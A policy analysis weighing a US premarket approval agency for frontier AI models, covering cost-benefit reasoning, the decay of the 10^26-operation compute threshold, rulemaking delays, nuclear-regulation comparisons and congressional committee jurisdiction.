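The best argument for requiring approval is that it gives a company a reason to look for dangers in its own product. If a company faces legal consequences only after harm occurs, looking for dangers may create evidence against it, while not looking lets it truthfully say it was unaware. If it cannot sell without approval, it loses money every day that evidence is missing. A former FDA chief counsel told the Ada Lovelace Institute that companies therefore have an "interest in educating the FDA about the technology".

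The AI Now Institute draws on the work of the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA made companies find out. Much of this knowledge helps competitors and doctors as well as the company that paid for it, so the market would produce too little of it without a legal requirement. AI is similar in that developers know far more about their models than anyone else and have commercial reasons to keep much of that knowledge secret.

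A company that must produce evidence will prefer favorable evidence. The FDA guards against this by approving the design of a trial before the results exist. It can also demand the underlying data, inspect the company's records and publish its own analysis. These safeguards would be easier to apply to AI than the trials. For instance, an agency could agree with a developer on a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before training ended, then have its own staff repeat part of the test.

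No test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill, since a cleverer prompt or some extra training may bring it out. A large drug trial settles most of the important doubts about a drug, but doubts about a frontier model may remain however long the developer tests it. If developers must prove that a model is safe before releasing it, they cannot release it when the evidence is unclear, so a strict rule could block nearly every advanced model. A statute would therefore have to state how much assurance is enough, and that threshold may matter more than who has to meet it.

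### The case against approval

Critics argue that a regulator has more to lose from approving a product that kills people than from delaying one that would have saved lives. Deaths from an approved product have identifiable victims and lead to congressional hearings, while almost nobody can identify the people who died because of a delay. Officials who want to protect their careers will therefore ask for more testing. The FDA's history supports this. No agency has gained as much from approving a good drug quickly as the FDA gained from refusing to approve thalidomide. That refusal made its reputation and helped justify a large expansion of its powers, as the AI Now Institute notes.

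The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs quickly. Congress introduced industry fees in 1992 to speed up reviews, and later created faster routes to approval after lobbying by drug companies. The harm from delaying an AI model would be more visible than the harm from delaying a drug, because the developer could advertise what the model does and customers could see similar products on sale abroad. An AI agency might therefore be too lenient, especially if about five developers paid most of its budget. The AI Now Institute warns that the FDA already has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage over it.

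In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call approval a recipe for "technological stagnation". Part of the worry is that approval favors rich firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that a full set of clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large corporations can afford, and that this can lead to monopolies and high prices. Frontier developers could afford such costs, so the problem would be worse at the institute's proposed second gate, which would cover many small companies that build medical or educational products on someone else's model.

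The most influential objection in Washington is that foreign rivals will not wait. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", said that an FDA for AI could cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as putting the American lead at only six to nine months, which is shorter than a ten-month review. However, a rule about release would not stop a company from training its next model during the review, so delaying sales by ten months need not delay research by as much. Losing revenue and customer feedback would still slow the company somewhat.

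A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that an American review protects Americans only as long as foreign developers cannot match the model or choose not to release one like it. The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because the drug stayed largely outside the country while the FDA delayed approval. It would not have the same protection if a Chinese company published a dangerous model, because anyone could download the model and use it to launch a cyberattack from anywhere.

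### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of harm

A simple calculation shows which assumption matters most. Suppose a new model is worth $500 million a month to its users and developer, beyond what existing models provide. A ten-month review, the FDA's standard target, would then cost $5 billion in lost benefits, and a two-month review would cost $1 billion. Suppose also that a catastrophe caused by the model would do $500 billion in damage, and that a review would prevent half of such catastrophes. All four figures are illustrative.

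The review is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *B* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe if nobody reviewed it, *q* is the share of catastrophes that a review prevents, *H* is the damage, *B* is the monthly benefit and *D* is the delay in months.

| Chance of catastrophe without review (*p*) | Expected damage prevented | Two-month review ($1 billion) | Ten-month review ($5 billion) |
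|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $12.5 billion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1 in 100 | $2.5 billion | Worthwhile | Too costly |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.25 billion | Too costly | Too costly |

The ten-month review breaks even when *p* is 2 percent, and the two-month review breaks even when *p* is 0.4 percent. A review that took the full 90 days allowed by the Romney group's bill would break even at 0.6 percent.

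The result depends most on *p*, the assumed chance of catastrophe. Reasonable estimates of the monthly benefit might differ by a factor of ten, but estimates of *p* differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate it. A drug regulator deciding whether to approve a drug has trial data to estimate its risks. The size of the damage can also be decisive for someone who thinks human extinction is possible, because almost any delay would then be worthwhile.

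Foreign competition can lower *q*. If a comparable model is free to download from abroad, a review might prevent only 5 percent of catastrophes instead of half, and even the two-month review would break even only at a *p* of 4 percent. Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money, because the people who repair software flaws would also have to wait for a model that finds them.

By this calculation, short reviews of a few models are better than long reviews of many. If an agency could easily identify the most dangerous models, it would delay only those with a high *p* and avoid most of the losses from delay.

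### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

In May 2026 the press reported that the Trump administration planned to vet frontier models before release. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) soon asked whether this meant an FDA for AI in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, a discussion on the legal site Lawfare. Trump postponed the signing ceremony for the order on May 21 and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 kept testing voluntary, and Sacks cited its ban on new licensing to answer fears that it could turn into an FDA for AI, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters.

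The firmest statement came a month later from Sriram Krishnan, who had helped shape Trump's AI action plan. Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026) reported that he was due to leave the White House at the end of June. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times in an interview published on July 3. According to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), he said the administration opposed red tape and did not want to pick winners and losers. He thought a central agency would slow progress by forcing developers to hire lawyers before releasing anything. He added that such an agency was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

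The timing was awkward because developers had just learned that the government could keep a model off the market without an approval agency. Only weeks before, as the Financial Times noted, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest Mythos model and OpenAI had paused the launch of GPT-5.6.

Two weeks after the interview, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the administration's approach might be worse than an FDA for AI. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, because a drug company knows what it must submit, roughly how long the review will take and how to challenge a refusal, while Anthropic had no published standard to meet in June. An approval agency would still intervene far more often, since every covered model would have to wait for its decision, and the White House has stopped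 only a few.

*We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, supports approval before release. It argues that companies have already broken their voluntary commitments, so a government that relies on their cooperation has little protection. Krishnan's objection to lawyers and paperwork does not address that problem.

The administration has kept to his position and urged other countries to adopt it. On September 1, 2026, it told the G20 economies that an approval system would delay new products and undermine innovation, according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026). Krishnan's promise covers only Trump's presidency, and a later president could sign a law creating such an agency.

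## Whether an agency's rules could keep up: the training-compute threshold

A ten-month review may be tolerable for a drug, but AI changes faster, and critics of a federal AI agency argue that its rules would be out of date before they took effect. This lag is called the pacing problem. A good test is the rule that American proposals have borrowed most often, a compute threshold that regulates any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold dates from October 2023, and developers can probably now match the abilities it was meant to cover with a small fraction of that computing.

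### Where the number came from

The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order was meant for models that could help amateurs make weapons, automate cyberattacks or evade human control. Nobody can be sure before training a model what it will be able to do, so the order also needed a trigger that a company could check in advance. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set this at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These are totals for the whole training run, regardless of how fast the computers are. Both figures were stopgaps until the commerce secretary wrote technical conditions, which the order required and said should be updated regularly.

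The order did not explain the choice of 10^26 operations, but the threshold was useful in practice because it lay just above every model on the market. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the threshold arbitrary. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the people behind such rules conceded that the number was an imperfect way to separate existing models from the next generation. California state senator Scott Wiener, who used it in SB 1047, said it excluded models that testing had already shown could not cause critical harm.

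The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. Biden's order would only have required the developer to send the government some reports, so his objection works better against a ban. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the more serious criticism that there was "no clear scientific support" for using computing power as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using the threshold only to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. A threshold used this way can still work if it catches some harmless models, but it fails if dangerous ones fall below it.

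President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but its threshold remained in use. Both groups of senators put it in their bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation put it in its blueprint. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, use it too. All of them kept the 2023 figure, although AI training had become much more efficient since then.

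### How fast the threshold decays

Suppose the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, a model that just matches what 10^26 operations could originally produce needs only

*C*(*t*) = 10^26 / *r*^*t*

operations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) puts *r* at about 3, citing research from 2024. After three years the answer is 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A developer could then reach the original capability with less than 4 percent of the threshold and would not have to report anything.

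More recent estimates of *r* are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a weighted average and 16 from a median.

| Yearly factor (*r*) | Source of the estimate | Operations needed after three years |
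|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI, low end | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Research from 2024 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^23 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 50 | Epoch AI, high end | 8 × 10^20 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^20 |

If Ho's best guess is right, the threshold would now have to be a thousand times lower to cover models with the capability it was set for. The bottom rows are hard to take literally. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies seldom disclose how much computing they used, and he suspects that some of the gains appear only in very large training runs. If so, a small developer would need more computing than the formula implies.

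Ho also thinks that most of the improvement may come from better data. One source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the computing. Distillation is somewhat reassuring for a regulator because the teacher may have crossed the threshold first, in which case officials would have seen the capability before it spread to smaller models. This does not help if the teacher was trained abroad.

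The factor *r* is easy to confuse with another figure from the same research group, but putting that figure into the formula would be a mistake. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. This is the dollar cost of running a finished model, which cheaper chips and stiffer competition can lower without reducing the computation needed for training. For one test of graduate-level science, it fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given performance fell five- to tenfold a year, had to remove the effects of hardware prices and the market to isolate technical progress.

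Low running costs also weaken the threshold, because they make it easier for users to let a model work longer on a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can greatly change a model's risks with no extra training. Total training compute also doesn't always rise from one flagship model to the next. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

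### Whether to raise the number or lower it

Growing training budgets are pushing more models over the threshold, even though efficiency gains let capable models stay below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025 and forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their day.

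Whether an agency should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. If Congress wants to supervise the handful of leading companies, the threshold has to rise with their budgets. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends lowering it, which is necessary if Congress wants to know about every model that could help someone make a pathogen. The paper also warns that a compute threshold would stop working entirely if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

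Most of the federal proposals are meant to achieve both things, which a single threshold cannot do. Lowering the threshold would also give the agency more work. In the same forecast, 165 models exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, about twice as many as exceed 10^26. A threshold of 10^23, which Ho's best guess would require, would cover many more, including models from universities and small companies. An agency could cope with that only if crossing the threshold triggered a quick step, such as a short form or an automated test, and if it reserved its experts for models that performed alarmingly well.

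### Why federal rules are slow

Once an agency has decided to change a number, it normally has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The usual process is called notice-and-comment rulemaking:

1. Staff gather evidence and draft a proposal. For an expensive rule they also estimate the costs and benefits.
2. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft if it is significant, normally for up to 90 days. In February 2025 Trump extended this review to independent commissions.
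3. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. It answers the important comments in writing and revises the rule. A large enough change can mean a second round of comments.
5. The White House reviews the final version.
6. The agency publishes the rule, which as a rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major one.
7. Opponents sue.

A court can strike down a rule it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. An agency therefore needs a defensible record even to loosen a rule. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could avoid most of this second problem by stating plainly that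 the agency may set and change the threshold.

Agencies spend so long protecting a rule against lawsuits that they avoid writing new rules or changing old ones, a problem legal scholars call ossification. The law professor Thomas McGarity popularized the term in 1992. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described how the federal auto safety agency, after losing in court, moved from writing standards to ordering recalls. An AI agency could do something similar by deciding each license separately, but it would be less predictable.

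The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. If an agency takes *L* years to revise a threshold, the old number is wrong by a factor of *r*^*L* by the time the agency replaces it. With a four-year delay, that factor is 81 if *r* is 3 and 10,000 if *r* is 10.

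These averages may be misleading, because auditors tend to study difficult rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied much larger sets of federal rules in papers published in 2010 and 2012. They found that agencies kept issuing many rules, mostly fairly quickly, and that extra procedure was not consistently associated with extra delay. The law professor Richard Pierce replied that most rules are minor, and that ossification affects the few that matter. The two sides are partly measuring different things. A count of ordinary rules can be high while the most valuable ones are stalled, and it cannot include rules that an agency was deterred from proposing.

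A revised AI threshold would be short and technical, like the rules that go through easily, but several of the richest companies in the country would care about the result, which puts it closer to Pierce's cases. Most of them would welcome a higher threshold. A lower one would cover more developers, who would have strong reason to sue, yet an agency would need to lower the threshold quickly to keep covering models that pose the same level of danger.

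### What happened to the 2023 reporting rule

The Commerce Department's attempt to carry out Biden's order is the closest thing to a direct test. The department sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order, but didn't propose a regulation until September 11, more than ten months after the order. Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on training runs planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024).

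The department had been told to define the technical conditions anew, but it proposed the same threshold of 10^26. It said this still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, including owners of large computing clusters. It also promised to update the conditions over time. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal that November, and two months later Trump rescinded the order on which the rule was based.

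This is fairly good evidence for the pacing objection, because the department already had a threshold and only a few companies to cover, all of them well resourced. But the survey collected information from the same industry within months. A regulator with a standing power to ask questions would depend much less on an up-to-date rule.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Critics of licensing often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has regulated civilian reactors since 1975. In a May 2025 executive order, Trump complained that only two of the reactors the commission had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

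The commission is a mixed example. Vogtle's owners applied for a license in 2008 and got it about four years later, in 2012. Construction took more than eleven years, with huge cost overruns, and the reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand for electricity also discouraged utilities from ordering reactors. No regulator could have fixed those problems, though a stricter one can make building more expensive.

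NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, is a better example for the critics. It applied for certification of a 50-megawatt design at the end of 2016. The commission's staff finished the technical review in August 2020, but certifying a design requires a formal rule, which the commission did not issue until January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, so it had to apply again, and the commission approved that version in May 2025. A frontier developer would have replaced its model several times during the rulemaking stage.

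The commission's rules were also written for large water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. In January 2019 Congress gave the commission until the end of 2027 to write a framework that would suit any reactor technology. The commission published the proposed rule in October 2024, almost six years after Congress asked for it.

Reform has since sped up. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the commission to work more efficiently and lowered some fees. Trump's order set a limit of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and required the commission to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In December 2025 its staff completed the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. Some of the earlier delay was evidently avoidable. But Trump also dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher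 Hanson, in June 2025, and commissioners who can lose their jobs while the president is demanding faster approvals may find it hard to refuse one.

### Rules that are easier to change

The simplest remedy is to set the number in a regulation rather than in the statute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which is 10^25 operations, without a full vote of the European Parliament. The act has no formula for updating the number automatically, so officials still have to decide to change it. California gave its officials less power. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

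Congress is usually slower than an agency, and a threshold of 10^26 operations set by federal statute would remain until both chambers voted to change it. The pacing problem is in this respect a reason to give an agency discretion. It is an argument against an agency mainly for people who would rather have no advance rules and rely on the courts.

Trump's order of June 2026 goes furthest in this direction. The text in the Federal Register sets no numerical threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The director can do this quickly because the program is voluntary. If a company could be fined for misjudging whether its model was covered, it would have a strong claim to know the threshold beforehand.

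An automatic formula would avoid the delay, for instance by dividing the threshold by 3 every year, but nobody knows the right divisor. If the formula used 3 and the right divisor was 10, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. The Commerce Department tried a different kind of automatic adjustment in its January 2025 export rule on AI models. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted any that were less powerful than the best open model. The exemption would have widened as open models improved. This suits export control, since there is little point in restricting what anyone can download. It would be a poor safety rule, though, because one reckless open release would free every weaker model from oversight.

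### Interim rules and expiry dates

That export rule was also an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and comments were due by May 15, the day companies had to start complying with most of it, according to the official text of *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on FR Tracker. Export controls are largely exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. Other agencies can skip advance comment only for "good cause", which courts read narrowly, so Congress would have to write the power to issue rules this way into an AI agency's statute.

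The next administration also dropped the rule quickly, before most companies had to follow it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the administration announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Companies might reasonably put off spending money to comply with rules that can appear and disappear this quickly.

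Expiry dates force someone to review a rule. The seven years in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the nine in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation are far too long to keep a compute threshold current. An expiry date of a year or two on the threshold alone would be more useful, but the statute would have to specify what happens if the agency doesn't update the threshold in time. If the rule lapsed, companies that disliked it could escape it by delaying its replacement. Keeping the old threshold in force until the new one was ready would be safer.

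Even an annual revision could come too late. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyberattack skills. A dangerous ability might therefore appear in a closed model and then in one that anyone can download for free between two revisions.

### Setting the outcome instead of the number

A law could regulate what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it. It might forbid the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Such a rule would not go out of date as training became more efficient, and it would cover a distilled model as well as the model it was distilled from.

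The tests behind it would still become outdated. Ho notes that AI benchmarks become too easy so quickly that researchers struggle to track progress over long periods, and a regulator would have the same problem. The agency would have to keep replacing its tests, and if each replacement required notice and comment, it would again struggle to keep up. Congress could let the agency publish new tests as technical guidance while keeping the outcome in a formal rule. Companies would probably sue over that too, since a change of test can decide whether a model passes.

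An outcome rule also needs a way to decide which models to test, and training compute is still the easiest one to use. The two work best together, with a deliberately low compute threshold to identify models for testing and an outcome standard to judge them. Biden's order partly combined them, since it based its definition on dangerous abilities and used a compute threshold to trigger reports.

### Licensed private regulators

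*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes leaving the detailed rules to competing private firms. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government would check the results and could revoke the license of a regulator that failed.

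Private regulators could change their methods in weeks, without a comment period, and try several approaches at once. They would also compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the required outcome. This could work well for self-driving cars, because the government can count crashes and compare the regulators' records.

For catastrophic risks from frontier models, a safety record would not distinguish a careless private regulator from a careful one, because both would report no disasters, possibly for years. The careless one would also be cheaper and more popular with its clients. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that paid them wanted high ratings for mortgage securities. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent such leniency, but, as with private audits, that oversight requires much of the expertise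 a public agency would have needed to regulate directly.

The market for private regulators would also be very small. The United States has about five frontier developers, so a regulator that lost one client could lose a fifth of the whole market, and would hesitate to fail that client's model. A common fund and government-assigned examiners, as in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint, would weaken this pressure but leave less of a market.

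## Why Congress has not created an agency

In 2023, when several senators and companies wanted a licensing agency, the Senate majority leader made AI a personal priority. His effort ended in May 2024 with a list of suggestions for existing committees. One reason no agency resulted is committee jurisdiction, the division of subjects that determines which congressional committees may write a bill and oversee an agency. Jurisdiction helps explain why so many bills give new duties to existing departments, but it is a weaker explanation for why Congress has passed so little, because AI bills that needed only one committee also failed.

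### The closed forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a working group with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Committee chairs usually lead on a new subject, and Fortune (2024) called Schumer's role unusual for a majority leader. After three briefings for senators, the four held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Any senator could attend, but the press and the public could not.

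Schumer opened the first forum, on September 13, by saying its purpose was "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass", according to the law firm Mintz (2023). The forums led to a roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose appendix lists 31 participants in the first forum. About half were current or former executives or staff of technology companies, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang. Three led labor unions, and one, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, was a university researcher. Later forums had a broader mix of participants. The one on jobs included unions representing nurses, hotel workers and electrical workers. In all, more than 150 experts took part in the forums.

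According to Fortune (2024), Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone at the first forum whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that "every single person raised their hand". Participants could agree to that without supporting a new agency. Musk said afterwards that AI needed a referee, but IBM, whose chief executive was on the list of participants, had told the Senate four months before the forum that it opposed a new agency.

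Participants at the second forum, on October 24, disagreed about creating an agency. Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain software company Altana, told VentureBeat that "the most extreme positions" included a new federal agency to license all of AI. He welcomed the "pretty firm and persuasive objections" and worried about five or six companies controlling the technology. The meeting was closed, so outsiders could not check how many participants wanted an agency or what kind they had in mind. An agency that licensed "all things AI" would have gone much further than Altman's proposal, which covered only the most powerful models.

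On January 23, 2024, Senators Bennet, Graham, Warren and Welch, the sponsors of the two digital platform bills, also urged Schumer in writing to make a new agency a priority in his AI work. Nextgov's *Congress should create an agency to oversee digital platforms, senators write* (2024) quotes their view that more complex technology "requires a new federal agency".

### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024. Its most specific number was a spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense, which it took from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That is more than 600 times what Romney's group proposed in December 2024 for its office to review frontier models.

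On regulation, the four senators mostly referred questions to committees. They asked them to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, how open and closed releases differ, and whether developers need new liability rules. They also wanted a framework for deciding when a powerful model should require an export license, and when it would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Anyone designing a licensing agency would have to settle most of these points first.

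The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed "industry standards". They supported funding for the AI Safety Institute, the testing center that became CAISI. They did not propose a new regulator or argue against one. Omitting the question made it easier for two Democrats and two Republicans to sign the same document, but it also meant that nobody in the Senate leadership took responsibility for an agency bill.

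The group had always planned to hand its work to the committees. It wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and that it aimed to complement the committees' work. After the last forum, Rounds said it was "time for the committees to actually step in", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The roadmap proposed no specific legislation (Washington Times, 2024). Schumer defended its limits at a press conference, saying that Congress could not solve every problem AI presents but could "lay down a base of smart, bipartisan policy proposals" (WFDD).

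The harshest recent criticism comes from Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. They had written to Schumer in June 2023 to ask for public hearings. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that technology executives got extraordinary access, that the roadmap contained little about guardrails, and that secrecy left the public without a reason to demand a law. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

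The two are right about access, at least for the first forum. Their claim that secrecy helped defeat the legislation is harder to accept, because Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings in the same months and published a licensing plan that got no further than the roadmap. Open forums would still have been worth holding, because they would have given voters a record of who opposed an agency and why.

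### Which committees claim a part of AI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025, updated May 2026), a guide for congressional staff, lists eight Senate and seven House committees that can claim jurisdiction over AI. The table arranges them by subject.

| Part of AI policy | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and the FTC | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
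| Technical standards and model testing at the Commerce Department | Commerce | Science; Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| The Energy Department's national laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science; Energy and Commerce |
| Courts, crimes and civil rights | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Civilian cyber defense | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
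| Military uses | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| The National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Treaties and diplomacy | Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs |

This list is incomplete. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election law, approved three bills on AI in elections. The appropriations committees would set an agency's funding each year.

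Committees have tended to give AI work to agencies they already oversee. Senate Commerce and House Science each advanced a bill to put the AI Safety Institute, or something similar, into law. House Foreign Affairs advanced a bill to let the president require export licenses for dangerous AI systems, and Senate Intelligence advanced one to set up an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency. The AI bill for the Energy Department came from the Senate's energy committee.

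Members may trust the agencies they know best, so the pattern does not prove that they are protecting their committees' jurisdiction. It also has a clear exception, since Blumenthal and Hawley ran a Judiciary subcommittee and still proposed putting their testing program in the Energy Department. But nobody in Congress has the job of proposing a new agency, while each existing one has committee members who know its staff and want it to do more.

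### Where one agency bill would go

Suppose a senator and a House member introduce the same bill to create a commission that licenses frontier models. The bill moves CAISI into the commission. The commission takes over export licensing for AI models from the Bureau of Industry and Security, tests models at the national laboratories, and can hire outside the civil service rules. Anyone who releases a model without a license can go to prison.

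The Senate normally refers a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates in it. In practice the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, decides which committee that is, and would probably choose Commerce. In the House, the Speaker names a primary committee, probably Energy and Commerce in this case, and can also send the bill to other committees for the parts that concern them. Science could claim the provisions on transferring CAISI and using the laboratories, Foreign Affairs those on export licenses, Judiciary those on prison terms, and Oversight those on hiring rules.

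The committees that would lose the most authority are those that would have little say over the new commission. Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs would no longer oversee export licenses for AI models, which in June 2026 turned out to be the government's strongest power over a frontier company. House Science would lose oversight of CAISI unless it shared oversight of the commission. Senate Commerce would lose it too, but would probably gain oversight of the whole commission.

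A House committee that receives part of a bill can delay the bill unless the Speaker sets a deadline, or it can agree to release the bill if the part it dislikes is removed. The chair of Senate Banking would have no formal power to block a bill in another committee. But the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent, so any senator can, by objecting, force the majority leader to spend days of floor time on a bill, and leaders are willing to do that for few bills.

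A sponsor can avoid most of these fights by giving the power to a department that already has part of it. If the same bill only put CAISI into law and added to its duties, the export licenses would stay where they were and no committee would lose jurisdiction. That bill would be easier to pass, but two House committees could still compete for it. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, who chairs the Science subcommittee on research and technology, had just released a bipartisan draft. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that month that he would look to Energy and Commerce for AI legislation and not to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Scalise may have disliked the draft itself, so this was not necessarily a dispute over jurisdiction.

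Something besides committee jurisdiction was stopping AI bills on the Senate floor. In 2024 the Rules Committee approved bills on AI in elections that lay within its jurisdiction, moved no agency and threatened no other committee's chair, but they still did not become law.

### The Department of Homeland Security

Congress has previously created an agency that spanned many committees' jurisdictions. President George W. Bush resisted the idea of a homeland security department for months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, then proposed one in June 2002 and signed the law creating it that November. The department combined all or part of 22 agencies, each overseen by its own committees.

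House leaders got the bill through by going around the usual process. They set up a temporary select committee under the majority leader, Dick Armey. A dozen existing committees could send it recommendations until July 12, but they could not hold up the bill. The select committee then wrote the version that the House passed two weeks later.

Congressional committees kept their jurisdiction over parts of the Department of Homeland Security after it was created. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it urged each chamber to give one committee the main responsibility for oversight. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005, and the Senate had already given its governmental affairs committee that role. But the Senate Commerce Committee kept the Coast Guard and airport security, the House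 and Senate Judiciary committees kept immigration, and later counts of the bodies overseeing the department exceeded 100.

Scattered committee jurisdiction need not prevent a new agency if the president wants one and congressional leaders impose a deadline. Once created, though, an AI agency would have trouble answering to many committees because it would be much smaller than the Department of Homeland Security, which began with about 170,000 employees and could spare some to prepare testimony. An agency with 200 employees and 15 committees to answer to might have to take its best technical staff off testing models to write briefings for Congress. Committees could also give it conflicting orders, for example if the Banking Committee wanted stricter controls on a model that the Commerce Committee wanted on sale.

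### Lobbying

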